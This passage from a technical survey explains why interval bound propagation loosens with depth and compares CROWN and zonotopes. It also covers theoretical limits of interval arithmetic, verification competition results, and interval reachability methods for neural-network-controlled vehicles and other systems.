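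This loss is the wrapping effect, with layers in place of time steps. Each layer rotates the square of possible values by 45 degrees, apart from a reflection and a change of scale, so ten layers give the same 32-fold excess as ten such rotations of a square in a differential equation.

### The number of boxes

Splitting the input into smaller boxes tightens the bounds but takes a lot of computation. On a box of radius $r$, the true output radius is $32r$ and IBP gives $1{,}024r$, so IBP needs boxes 1/32 as wide as an exact method does to reach the same output width. It therefore needs $32^2 = 1{,}024$ times as many boxes for two inputs, and $32^n$ times as many for $n$ inputs if the overestimation is the same in every direction. For six state variables, the factor is about a billion.

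The same factor applies when a solver such as dReal splits boxes until a constraint's range is narrower than the tolerance δ. On a box of radius $r$, IBP's range for one output is $2{,}048r$ wide, so reaching δ = 1 everywhere requires splitting each input into 2,048 parts, or about 4.2 million boxes. Exact bounds would need 64 parts per input, or 4,096 boxes. A smaller δ increases both numbers by the same factor. Each additional layer doubles the ratio between them on average.

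A verifier rarely has to split this finely, because it can discard a box as soon as the bound satisfies the requirement. With boxes of equal size, IBP must split each input into 11 parts, giving 121 boxes, to prove that the first output is at least 900. If the threshold is 990, which leaves a margin of 2, it must split each input into 496 parts, giving 246,016 boxes.

The verifier has to split both inputs, even though the first output depends only on $x_1$. If the inputs have radii $r_1$ and $r_2$, IBP's output radius is $512(r_1+r_2)$, so the uncertainty in $x_2$ contributes $512r_2$ however finely the verifier splits $x_1$.

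### Linear bounds and zonotopes

CROWN, the method that Harapanahalli and colleagues use for their controller, bounds the network with linear functions of its input:

$$\underline C\,x+\underline d\ \le\ N(x)\ \le\ \overline C\,x+\overline d\qquad\text{for every } x \text{ in the box.}$$

It turns these into numbers only at the end. For the lower bound, it uses the lower end of each input's interval if that input's coefficient is positive and the upper end if it is negative.

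CROWN finds the coefficients by working backwards from an output. For the first output of the ten-layer network, it starts with $(1,0)$ and multiplies by $W$ once per layer, which gives $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$, $(2,2)$, $(4,0)$ and eventually $(32,0)$. The second coefficient returns to zero after every second multiplication. The lower and upper functions are both $1{,}024 + 32x_1$, so the bounds are exactly $[992,1056]$ without splitting.

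Propagating a zonotope forwards through the network gives the same answer. The input square is a centre plus adjustable multiples of the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. These vectors become $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ after one layer, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ after two, and $(32,0)$ and $(0,32)$ after ten.

For a linear network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and input radius $r$, Mao and colleagues give the true output radius as $|W_L\cdots W_1|\,r$ and IBP's as $|W_L|\cdots|W_1|\,r$. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so terms of opposite sign cannot cancel.

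### A ReLU that can be on or off

Linear bounds stop being exact when a unit's input range $[l,u]$ has $l<0<u$, because no straight line matches ReLU over the whole range. CROWN bounds ReLU from above by the line from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$, and from below by a line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. A zonotope uses a band between two parallel lines and adds a new variable for the position within the band.

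To see the effect, remove the biases from the first layer and keep the nine later layers active. The first layer then computes

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

and both ReLUs have inputs in $[-2,2]$. The other nine layers multiply by $W^9 = 16W$, so the outputs are $16(a+b)$ and $16(a-b)$, plus constants.

| Method | Width of first output | Width of second output |
|---|---|---|
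| True range | 32 | 64 |
| CROWN with the best slopes | 48 | 64 |
| Zonotope | 64 | 64 |
| IBP | 1,024 | 1,024 |

CROWN's error comes from the upper line, which is $z/2+1$ for an input $z$ in $[-2,2]$. Adding the lines for $a$ and $b$ gives $a+b\le x_1+2\le 3$, but the true maximum is 2. The zonotope also loses precision at the lower end, because its band allows negative values. Even so, the nine later layers add no further error to it, so its worst overestimation is a factor of 2, compared with 32 for IBP. If those layers also had undecided units, each would add error, and linear bounds would loosen with depth too.

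Branch-and-bound closes these gaps by splitting an undecided unit into two cases: on, where its output equals its input, and off, where its output is zero. Here the four combinations make $a+b$ equal to $2x_1$, $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ or 0. None of these exceeds 2, so the upper bound becomes exact. With $k$ undecided units there can be $2^k$ cases, although a verifier can stop splitting a case once its bounds show whether the property holds. When there are few inputs, splitting the input boxes is often better.

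Mao and colleagues say that only about 1% of units are undecided for the image classifiers and perturbations that researchers usually study. The share may be higher for a controller, because a box of possible states can cover much more of the input space than a slight change to an image does.

### Networks with tight interval bounds exist

The same function can have loose interval bounds in one network and exact bounds in another. Take a ramp that is 0 up to $x=0$, rises to 0.5 at $x=0.5$ and stays there. Two ways to build it are

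$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12-\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)\big).$$

For $x$ in $[-1,1]$, IBP gives $[0,1]-[0,0.5]=[-0.5,1]$ for the version with a subtraction. For the nested version, the inner ReLU gives $[0,1.5]$, and subtracting this from $0.5$ gives $[-1,0.5]$. The outer ReLU then gives $[0,0.5]$, which is the true range. The nested version has one more layer, but $x$ occurs in it only once.

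Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that ReLU networks with nearly exact interval bounds exist for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended this to most common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh. Let $f$ be the function and δ any positive tolerance. Their theorem guarantees a network $N$ such that, for every box $B$ in the region,

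$$[\,l+\delta,\ u-\delta\,]\ \subseteq\ N^{\#}(B)\ \subseteq\ [\,l-\delta,\ u+\delta\,],$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the minimum and maximum of $f$ on $B$, and $N^{\#}(B)$ is the interval that IBP computes.

The proof cuts the range of $f$ into thin horizontal slices and builds a part of the network for each slice. Each part outputs roughly the full height of its slice where $f$ is above the slice and roughly zero where $f$ is below it. Each part combines indicator functions on a fine grid, which are close to 1 inside a block of grid cells and close to 0 away from it. In one dimension, an indicator is the difference between two steep steps, and a steep step is an activation function whose input is multiplied by a large number.

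Slices keep the interval bounds tight even if $B$ covers many grid cells. A slice below the minimum of $f$ on $B$ contributes its full height, and a slice above the maximum contributes almost nothing. Only the slices in between are uncertain, and their heights add up to roughly the true range of $f$ on $B$. If the network instead summed one bump per cell, each as high as $f$, the interval bounds would add up the uncertainty from every cell in $B$.

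### Such networks are hard to construct

The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Wang and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient construction exists. Their proof starts from the fact that networks can encode logic. If $X$ and $Y$ are 0 or 1, then $1-X$ is "not $X$", a step function of $X+Y-1.5$ is "$X$ and $Y$", and a step function of $X+Y-0.5$ is "$X$ or $Y$". A network can therefore output 1 when a logical formula is true and 0 when it is false.

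If we could find both ends of this network's output range to within less than ½, we could use them to solve two hard problems. The upper end would show whether some input makes the formula true, which is NP-complete, and the lower end would show whether every input does, which is coNP-complete. Wang and colleagues conclude that approximating a network's range is strictly harder than any NP-complete problem, assuming that coNP is not contained in NP. With a tolerance of ½ or more, the problem is trivial because ½ is an acceptable answer for both ends.

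An efficient way to turn any network into one with tight interval bounds would solve this problem, because a single IBP pass over the whole input region would then give the range. The conversion is therefore hard even if the original network is robust. This is a worst-case result, so training may still find suitable networks for particular tasks.

### A limit at zero margin

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that there are requirements interval analysis cannot verify for any ReLU network. In their example, the output must be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2, and IBP must prove the correct sign on every interval of radius less than 1 around each point. Networks with the correct signs exist, but IBP cannot prove all of these signs for any network, whatever the network's depth or shape.

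The output has to change sign at −1 and at 1, so by continuity it is 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network takes the same value at several points, there is a box strictly inside the box around those points for which IBP's output contains that value. So there is an interval $[a,b]$ with $-1<a\le b<1$ for which IBP's output contains 0. Some interval of radius less than 1 around 0 contains $[a,b]$, so IBP cannot prove that the output is positive on that larger interval.

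The proof of the general statement works through the network's operations, and addition shows the main idea. The pairs $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$ both sum to 2, as does $(1,1)$, the centre of the box around them. Once IBP replaces the pairs with this box, it cannot exclude the centre, even if the network never produces that point.

This is consistent with the existence theorem, which allows an error of δ. For any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, some network has interval bounds tight enough for the proof, but no single network works for all radii up to 1. Mirman and colleagues think their results explain why provably robust image classifiers are much less accurate than ordinary ones. The three-point theorem is weak evidence for that, because it applies only when the margin shrinks to zero. The difficulty of finding suitable networks seems a more likely explanation.

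Their theorem for networks with a single hidden layer applies even at a fixed margin. It covers networks whose output must alternate between −1 and 1 at the points 2, 4, 6 and so on. If there are at least $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ points, for a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot prove the correct sign within α of every point for any such network. At α = 0.5, this limit is nine points. In a single hidden layer, a ReLU that switches on as $x$ increases stays on for all larger $x$, so the network has to cancel old slopes with new ones, but IBP adds their absolute values. Deeper networks can avoid this, as the nested ramp does, so adding layers can make interval bounds tighter.

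### Measured tightness

Mao and colleagues define tightness as the radius of the smallest possible output box divided by the radius of IBP's box. Exact bounds have a tightness of 1, and the bounds in the ten-layer example have a tightness of $1/32\approx0.03$.

For a two-layer linear network with $d$ hidden units and random Gaussian weights, the tightness of IBP, meaning the expected radius of the exact output box divided by that of the IBP box, is provably about $\sqrt{\pi/(2d)}$. This is 0.125 for 100 units and 0.056 for 500. With $L$ layers, the tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to the power $L/2$, rounded down. For ten random layers with 100 units each, it is at most about 0.00003, so IBP overestimates the output radius more than 30,000 times. Smaller weights do not help, because they shrink both radii by the same factor.

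In experiments with ReLU networks, tightness before training also fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. The experiments measured tightness for input boxes so small that no ReLU switches on or off within them. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, this small-box tightness differed from the exact tightness by at most 0.5% for perturbations of up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at 0.1.

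The same architecture can have very different tightness depending on how it is trained. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer network on small colour images in several ways. Training on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to cause mistakes, gave a tightness of 0.001, while training directly on interval bounds gave 0.803. Among interval-trained networks of 3 to 13 layers, tightness fell with depth until 7 layers and then rose.

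Newer measurements by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, suggest that width can remain a problem even after training partly on interval bounds. They ran α,β-CROWN on seven-layer networks trained this way, with 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For small perturbations of 2/255, it timed out on 658 images with the standard-width network and 1,433 with a wider one. For perturbations of 8/255, it timed out on 134 and 132 images, respectively. Training for the smaller perturbation probably does less to remove cancellations.

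### Network sizes in the verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which verifiers try to prove or refute properties of given networks within a time limit. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 1,947 proofs.

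Two simpler entries give a rough idea of what each technique contributes. SuperSimple, which uses CROWN-type bounds without any splitting, found 544 proofs. Agate, which uses IBP and splits the input, found 254. The ten-layer example would suggest this order, but the counts are not directly comparable because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, Agate was an early implementation, and neither entered every benchmark.

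The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million in VGG-16, an image classifier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that VGG-16 was also the largest network in the previous contest. It accounts for only 18 of the 2026 problems, and some of those change a single pixel, so the high overall success rate is little evidence that verifiers can generally handle networks this large.

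The evidence is better for image classifiers with about 20 layers and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, which account for 400 problems. α,β-CROWN left 209 problems unsolved in the whole track, so it must have solved at least 191 of these 400. The team that proposed these problems had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. But it had also used CROWN to train the networks, so they were easier to verify than ordinary networks of the same depth.

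Networks in the control benchmarks are much smaller. The 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks each have 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Another benchmark contains safety certificates with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, for systems with two to six state variables. Size alone is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for a typical controller. But most of the contest's problems involve a single pass through a network, while a closed loop runs its controller again every period, on a box that earlier errors have already widened.

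Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only to within a small tolerance, so, as in δ-complete checking, a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both be correct. As of the 2026 contest, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it meets the conditions exactly.

### Depth or weights

If the −1 in $W$ becomes 1, IBP still gives a radius of 1,024 for the ten-layer network, but the true radius is now also 1,024. The overestimation disappears even though the depth and the sizes of the weights are unchanged, so depth and weight size alone do not cause it.

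The bounds are therefore loose because IBP cannot account for paths through the network whose effects cancel. Depth alone does not loosen them. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact for every input box of a two-layer linear network if and only if no two paths from the same input to the same output have effects of opposite sign. In the original example, $x_2$ reaches the first output of the second layer with weight +1 through one unit and −1 through the other.

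Such cancellations are common in networks with random or ordinarily trained weights, and the loss compounds from layer to layer. Removing all of them would severely restrict the network. In a two-layer linear network with $d$ inputs, $d$ outputs and no zero weights, only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the overall matrix could then be chosen freely, or 19 out of 100 for $d=10$.

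## Interval reachability of a vehicle steered by a neural network

Even perfect bounds on a controller's output can lead to useless bounds on the closed loop. For example, if the plant $\dot x = x + u$ with the controller $u = -2x$ is advanced in time steps of 0.1, the next state is $x + 0.1(x+u) = 1.1x + 0.1u$. This equals $0.9x$, so the state shrinks by a tenth at every step.

Now suppose that $x$ lies in $[-r, r]$, so the controller's exact output range is $[-2r, 2r]$. If a verifier stores this range as a separate box, its upper bound on the next state is $1.1r + 0.2r = 1.3r$. This bound pairs $x = r$ with $u = 2r$, which never occurs in the loop because the control at $x = r$ is $-2r$, which pushes the state back toward zero. Starting from $r = 1$, the true radius after ten steps is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, while the enclosure's radius is $1.3^{10} \approx 13.8$.

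The bounds are loose because the interval analysis does not account for the control opposing the state. A better network verifier would not tighten them, since the network's output range is already exact. Splitting the starting interval helps, but even for a system with a single variable, getting within 10% of the true radius takes nearly 400 pieces after ten steps and more than 15,000 after twenty.

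### One trajectory that bounds all the others

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, recover some of this information by bounding the motion of each face of the box separately. The idea is that a trajectory can leave a box only through a face. The upper end of variable $i$ therefore only has to move as fast as the fastest state on the face where $x_i$ equals that upper end:

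$$
\dot{\underline x}_i=\min_{z\in[\underline x,\overline x],\ z_i=\underline x_i} f_i(z),\qquad
\dot{\overline x}_i=\max_{z\in[\underline x,\overline x],\ z_i=\overline x_i} f_i(z).
$$

Here $f$ is the closed-loop dynamics. For $n$ state variables, this gives $2n$ ordinary differential equations, called the embedding system. One trajectory of the embedding system describes a moving box that contains every trajectory of the original system.

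The proof shows that a box that starts inside another stays inside it, because the minimum over a smaller face cannot be lower and the maximum cannot be higher. A single true trajectory is a box of zero width that satisfies the same equations, so it stays inside any box that contains its starting point. Replacing the exact minimum and maximum with looser bounds only makes the outer box larger.

The minimum and maximum of a derivative are easy to find when each variable is known to either increase or decrease it. If $\dot x_1 = x_2 - x_3$, the minimum is reached at the lower end of the interval for $x_2$ and the upper end of the interval for $x_3$. A decomposition function generalises this by separating the increasing and decreasing influences on each variable, and a system that has one is called mixed monotone. The 2023 method uses a decomposition function for the plant and CROWN's linear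 bounds for the network.

In the example, the upper face is the single point $x = r$, where the control is $-2r$, so the upper end moves at $r - 2r = -r$, which is exact. With separate boxes for $x$ and $u$, the upper end would move at $r + 2r = 3r$, and the box would grow like $e^{3t}$. The face argument works only in continuous time. In discrete time, a state can jump from the middle of the box past its edge, so the bound has to cover the whole box, which gives the factor of 1.3 again.

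### Interconnection and interaction

With more than one variable, a face contains many states, so a bound over the face can again lose the link between state and control. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023), by the same three authors, compares two ways to bound the closed loop. The interconnection approach computes a numerical range for the network's output on each face and substitutes it into the plant's equations. The interaction approach keeps the output as a linear function of the state, so that terms from the plant and the controller can cancel before the verifier takes any minimum or maximum.

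The paper shows the difference on a linear example:

$$\dot x_1=-2x_1+x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=x_1-2x_2+u,\qquad u=-3x_1-3x_2.$$

On the face $x_2=\xi_2$ of the box $|x_1|\le\xi_1$, $|x_2|\le\xi_2$, the interconnection approach bounds $x_1$ and $-3x_1$ separately, so its upper bound on the speed is $\xi_1+3\xi_1-5\xi_2=4\xi_1-5\xi_2$. The interaction approach first adds the two terms to get $-2x_1$, which lowers the bound to $2\xi_1-5\xi_2$. The last column of the table comes from solving the embedding equations.

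| Treatment of the control | Largest outward speed of the face $x_2=\xi_2$ | Long-run size of the box |
|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole box | $4\xi_1+\xi_2$ | grows like $e^{2t}$ |
| Interconnection | $4\xi_1-5\xi_2$ | shrinks like $e^{-t}$ |
| Interaction | $2\xi_1-5\xi_2$ | shrinks like $e^{-1.4t}$ |
| True trajectories | – | shrink like $e^{-3t}$ |

Most of the gain comes from computing bounds on each face of the box instead of over the whole box. The remaining gap between the interaction method's box and the true reachable set is due to wrapping. The bounds on each face are exact here, but the flow rotates the set while the box has to stay aligned with the axes.

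For a nonlinear plant, the interaction approach needs bounds on the plant's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. It expands the dynamics around a corner $(x_0,u_0)$ of the box:

$$f(x,N(x))=f(x_0,u_0)+M\,(x-x_0)+P\,(N(x)-u_0).$$

The matrices $M$ and $P$ are averages of the derivatives with respect to state and input, so they lie within the Jacobian bounds. Replacing $N(x)$ with its linear bound $Cx+d$ gives $x$ the combined coefficient $M+PC$. For the plant $\dot x=x+u$, this coefficient is $1+1\cdot(-2)=-1$. In discrete time the coefficient is $1.1-0.2=0.9$, so after ten steps the interaction approach gives the true radius of 0.35, while the interconnection approach gives 13.8.

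A real network's upper and lower linear bounds do not coincide. If we know only that $u$ lies within 0.1 of $-2x$, the radius follows $r\mapsto0.9r+0.01$ and settles at 0.1 instead of shrinking to zero, which is still much better than growing exponentially.

The paper proves that interaction is never looser than interconnection when the plant is linear. This ranking does not hold in general for nonlinear plants, because the expansion around a corner can lose precision that direct interval arithmetic keeps. With both variables in $[-0.1,0.1]$, direct evaluation of $(x_1+x_2)^2$ gives the exact range $[0,0.04]$, but the expansion gives $[-0.12,0.16]$. For $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, the expansion gives the exact range $[-0.18,0.22]$, but direct evaluation gives $[-0.22,0.22]$. Both methods give valid bounds, so the verifier can compute both and keep their intersection.

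### The vehicle

The vehicle's state consists of its two position coordinates, heading and speed. The network has two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. Jafarpour and colleagues trained it to imitate a slower controller that drives the vehicle to the origin around a circular obstacle by repeatedly solving an optimization problem. The training data consisted of 1.3 million pairs of state and control from 65,000 simulated runs of 5 seconds each.

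They computed tubes from a starting box 0.2 wide in each position coordinate and 0.02 wide in heading and speed, split into 16 pieces. They compared three ways to bound the network:

- **Global:** one output range for the whole box.
- **Hybrid:** one CROWN calculation for the whole box, whose linear bounds the method then evaluates on each face.
- **Local:** a separate CROWN calculation for each of the eight faces.

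The hybrid version, which reuses one set of linear bounds on all the faces, produced boxes close in size to the local ones and much smaller than the global ones. It took about as long as the global version, while the local version was much slower.

The later paper compared interconnection and interaction on a similar vehicle over 1.5 seconds, from a starting box half as wide in position. Interaction gave smaller boxes at first but lost this advantage at longer horizons. Jafarpour and colleagues attribute this to the Jacobian bounds, which loosen as the box widens. Intersecting the two results was better than using either alone. Bounding the Jacobian one variable at a time, while holding the remaining variables at the corner, also improved the results and added little to the run time.

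### Splitting boxes where they grow

Because one trajectory of the embedding system is cheap to compute, the method can afford to split the box into many pieces. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, choose where and when to split by measuring how fast each box grows. In each control period, the algorithm:

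1. integrates a box over a small fraction of the period, a tenth in the vehicle experiment;
2. extrapolates its growth to the end of the period, so that 3% growth in the first tenth becomes $1.03^{10}$, or 34%;
3. returns to the start of the period and halves the box along every variable if the predicted width exceeds a limit.

Each split of the vehicle's box produces 16 pieces. The user sets one limit on how many times the algorithm may split and another on how many levels get their own CROWN calculation. Pieces below those levels reuse the linear bounds of the box they came from. These bounds remain valid, and evaluating them on a smaller piece still gives a narrower range. Having separate limits is useful because CROWN usually takes most of the computing time.

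An error bound explains the design. Without disturbances, the distance from any true trajectory to the ends of its box is at most

$$e^{ct}r_0+\frac{e^{ct}-1}{c}\,\ell\,\varepsilon,$$

where $r_0$ is the initial distance, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the linear bounds on the network, and $\ell$ measures how strongly the input moves the plant. The rate $c$ bounds the expansion of the embedding system. Splitting the box reduces $r_0$, and new CROWN calculations reduce $\varepsilon$. If $c$ is negative, the box shrinks until only the network error keeps it open.

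Finding $c$ is difficult for a real network. The paper gives a simple upper bound, which is the plant's own rate plus $\ell$ times the network's steepest slope. For $\dot x=x+u$ with $u=-2x$, this bound is $1+1\cdot2=3$, although the embedding system's actual rate is −1. The bound is loose because it ignores the sign of the control, as separate boxes do.

The vehicle results cover five control periods, or 1.25 seconds, from the same starting box as the first experiment. Every run could split twice, and the volume is measured for the smallest box containing all the final pieces.

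| Splitting | Levels with new CROWN bounds | Run time (s) | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1.85 | 1.99 |
| Adaptive, position limit 0.2 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.69 |
| Adaptive, position limit 0.25 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.85 |
| Uniform | 2 | 4.27 | 0.80 |
| Adaptive, position limit 0.2 | 2 | 3.33 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive, position limit 0.25 | 2 | 2.64 | 0.99 |

Adaptive splitting with the tighter limit took 14% to 22% less time and gave slightly to moderately smaller sets. Computing new network bounds at the second level reduced the volume more, by 47% to 60%, but roughly doubled the time.

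Even the best result is much larger than the starting box. If the volumes cover all four variables, the starting volume was 0.000016, and the box grew about 15-fold per variable on average. The paper gives no volume for the true reachable set, so it is unclear how much of this growth is overestimation.

Harapanahalli and colleagues also compared their adaptive algorithm with other splitting methods on a simpler plant, a point mass on a line controlled by a network of 15 hidden ReLUs, over five time steps. The strongest tool from another group, ReachLP with uniform splitting, which handles linear plants, produced a final set of area 0.010 in 3.15 seconds. Their own earlier method gave an area of 0.0090 in 1.47 seconds, and the adaptive algorithm gave 0.0075 in 0.83 seconds. They describe the last result as a 33% gain in accuracy over ReachLP in a quarter of the time, though the area is only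 a quarter smaller. In the later paper on interaction, a run with the same nominal settings took 1.76 seconds and gave an area of 0.0099, which is still faster than ReachLP but hardly tighter.

These tubes are not yet fully rigorous. The theorems apply to exact solutions of the embedding system, but most of the experiments solve it with Euler's method, without the error bounds that a validated solver would compute.

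The zero-order hold creates another gap. The formula in the partitioning paper bounds the held input only on the faces of the box at the time the network reads the state, but a state that reaches a face midway through a period may have been well inside the box at that time. The formula can therefore miss states if the controller is steep and the hold is long. An example is $\dot x=u$ with $u=-5\max(0,\,x-0.5)$, held for 0.25 seconds and started from $[0,1]$. The state 1 moves to 0.375 and the state 0 stays at 0, so following the two ends gives $[0,0.375]$. But the state 0.5 stays at 0.5, outside that interval. A verifier can avoid the problem by using the output range for the whole box, but this gives looser bounds. The paper's error theorem avoids it by assuming continuous control.

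### Larger systems and rival tools

The method's main strength is speed in high dimensions. Jafarpour and colleagues tested it on a platoon in which a network steers the first vehicle and each of the others follows the one ahead using a simple feedback rule. The network again has two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The starting box is 0.05 wide in each position coordinate, the starting velocities are exact, and the tube covers 1.5 seconds. They compared the method with POLAR and JuliaReach, which use more detailed sets, such as Taylor models, to track how the control depends on the state. Run times are in seconds.

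| Vehicles | State variables | Interconnection | Interaction | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 9.4 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 14 | 13 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 43 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 316 | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.4 | 46 | 4,256 | failed |

With 50 vehicles, interconnection was about 1,800 times as fast as POLAR, and interaction about 90 times. The competing tools solved a slightly easier problem, without the disturbances or the limit on acceleration. Interaction gave tighter boxes than interconnection, but the paper compares them with POLAR only on run time, not on how tight the sets are. The network takes only the leader's four variables as input, so the test shows that the approach scales to larger plants, but not whether it scales to networks with more inputs.

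For a linear quadrotor model with six state variables and a network with two layers of 32 neurons, the earlier paper reports that its method computed boxes very similar to ReachLP's in 0.047 seconds, while ReachLP took 0.113 seconds.

The results were more mixed on problems from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers of physical systems. Jafarpour and colleagues proved three specifications:

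| Problem | Horizon (s) | Interval method (s) | POLAR (s) | JuliaReach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Obey a speed limit while docking a spacecraft | 40 | 0.24 | 43.7 | not attempted |
| Bring an oscillating cart into a target box | 5 | 5.59 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

The network in the docking problem is the largest of the three, with two layers of 256 neurons between layers of four. The cart problem required the most effort because the verifier had to intersect the interconnection bounds with interaction bounds from four corners and also track $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ as extra variables, which cuts the corners off the axis-aligned box. It took 40 times as long as POLAR. The method could not verify the competition's other problems, which Jafarpour and colleagues attribute to those problems' long horizons and the build-up of overestimation.

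### Controllers that solve an optimization problem

Some controllers compute each input by solving an optimization problem. A safety filter, for example, solves for the smallest change to a planned input that keeps the system out of a forbidden region. The filter can prevent collisions but leave a robot stuck beside an obstacle, at a resting point that the original controller did not have. A reachable tube can show this in advance, but the filter has no simple formula to bound.

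Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall’Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, train a network to imitate the filter, compute the network's tube, and widen it to allow for the difference. If the imitation error is at most $M$, the input moves the plant with strength $\ell$, and neighbouring trajectories separate at a constant rate $c$, the extra radius is

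$$\ell M\,\frac{e^{ct}-1}{c}.$$

With $\ell=1$ and an error of 0.19, this bound stays below 0.19 if trajectories converge at rate 1. If they diverge at rate 1, the bound exceeds 4,000 after 10 seconds. The method is therefore practical over long horizons only when the loop is stable.

In the first test, a point in the plane had to get past a circular obstacle to reach the origin. The network had three layers of 400 ReLUs and a maximum error of 0.19. Computing 10-second tubes from 12 starting boxes took about 2.15 seconds, and widening them took another 0.02 seconds. The tubes showed which boxes' trajectories head for the origin and which get stuck at the obstacle's edge. The second test had two forbidden regions and a network with three layers of 500 ReLUs and an error of 0.26. Computing nine tubes took 2.7 seconds, and all of them led to the origin.

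The theorem needs an error bound that holds everywhere in the region. The figures of 0.19 and 0.26 appear to be the largest errors measured in training, on grids of about 99,000 and 91,000 points, so they may not justify Ajeyemi and colleagues' description of the result as rigorous. With a bound on how fast the error can change between grid points, the measured errors would yield a bound for the whole region. A finite tube also shows only that the state ends up near a resting point, not that it converges there.

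Another follow-up paper, *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025), replaces the upright boxes with sets whose faces turn with the flow. For a linear system $\dot x=Ax$, a face with normal vector $\alpha$ stays the same distance from a reference trajectory if $\alpha$ follows $\dot\alpha=-A^{\mathsf T}\alpha$. A rotating square then stays a square of the same size, so wrapping disappears. For nonlinear systems, the faces also move outward to cover what the linear approximation leaves out, and interval arithmetic bounds that movement.

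Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a controller together with a proof that nearby trajectories converge. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, training took less than 10 minutes. Whether interval bounds can prove convergence can depend on how the condition is written, again because of the dependency problem. In a one-variable example where the condition requires a quantity to be at most zero, the standard form gives the range $[-5.75,1.5]$, which includes positive values and so doesn't prove the condition, while an equivalent form gives $[-5,0]$, which does.

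### Which specifications the tubes have to meet

Jafarpour and colleagues state their goal as a target-avoid problem: be in a target set at time $T$ and stay out of an unsafe set until then. In STL, this is

$$F_{[T,T]}(x\in\text{target})\ \wedge\ G_{[0,T]}(x\notin\text{unsafe}).$$

Each of the three competition problems has either this form or only half of it. For the vehicle, the papers report the size of the tube and the run time, but not whether obstacle avoidance was verified.

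Target-avoid problems suit boxes well because they fix one time for all trajectories. If the tube is exact, checking it against the target at time $T$ adds no imprecision. The bay requirement in the parking example fixes no such time, so even an exact tube may leave it undecided, as in the example of points moving along a line. Jafarpour and colleagues suggest building complex tasks from a sequence of target-avoid problems, but the user must then choose a time for each stage in advance.

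Computing a tight enough tube is harder than evaluating a full STL formula on the boxes, which the same research group's interval robustness does in one pass. The parking requirement covers 6 seconds, or 24 control periods, while the adaptive vehicle experiment covered only five periods. One way to cover more periods is to keep the control's dependence on the state from one period to the next, instead of returning to a plain box each time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* does this by applying CROWN to a Taylor model of the state, so the enclosure of the control is also a Taylor model in the same variables.

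## Competition benchmarks: tracking how the control depends on the state

ARCH-COMP has had a category for loops with neural controllers, called AINNCS (artificial intelligence and neural network control systems), since 2019. Because the entrants use different kinds of sets on the same problems, the results give some idea of how much it helps to track how the control depends on the state. The organisers, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, warned in the first year, in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2019), that simply joining a solver for differential equations to a network verifier, which loses this dependence, causes "severe overestimation errors". They needed 305 seconds to verify a cruise controller on a desktop computer. In 2026, three tools verified essentially the same problem on a server in 0.5 to 3.2 seconds.

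### Twelve benchmarks and their specifications

The newest results are in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. A dash in the table means the report gives no layer sizes.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps (horizon) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 (5 s) | keep a safe distance from a braking car |
| TORA, remain | 4 | 3 | 20 (20 s) | stay in a box |
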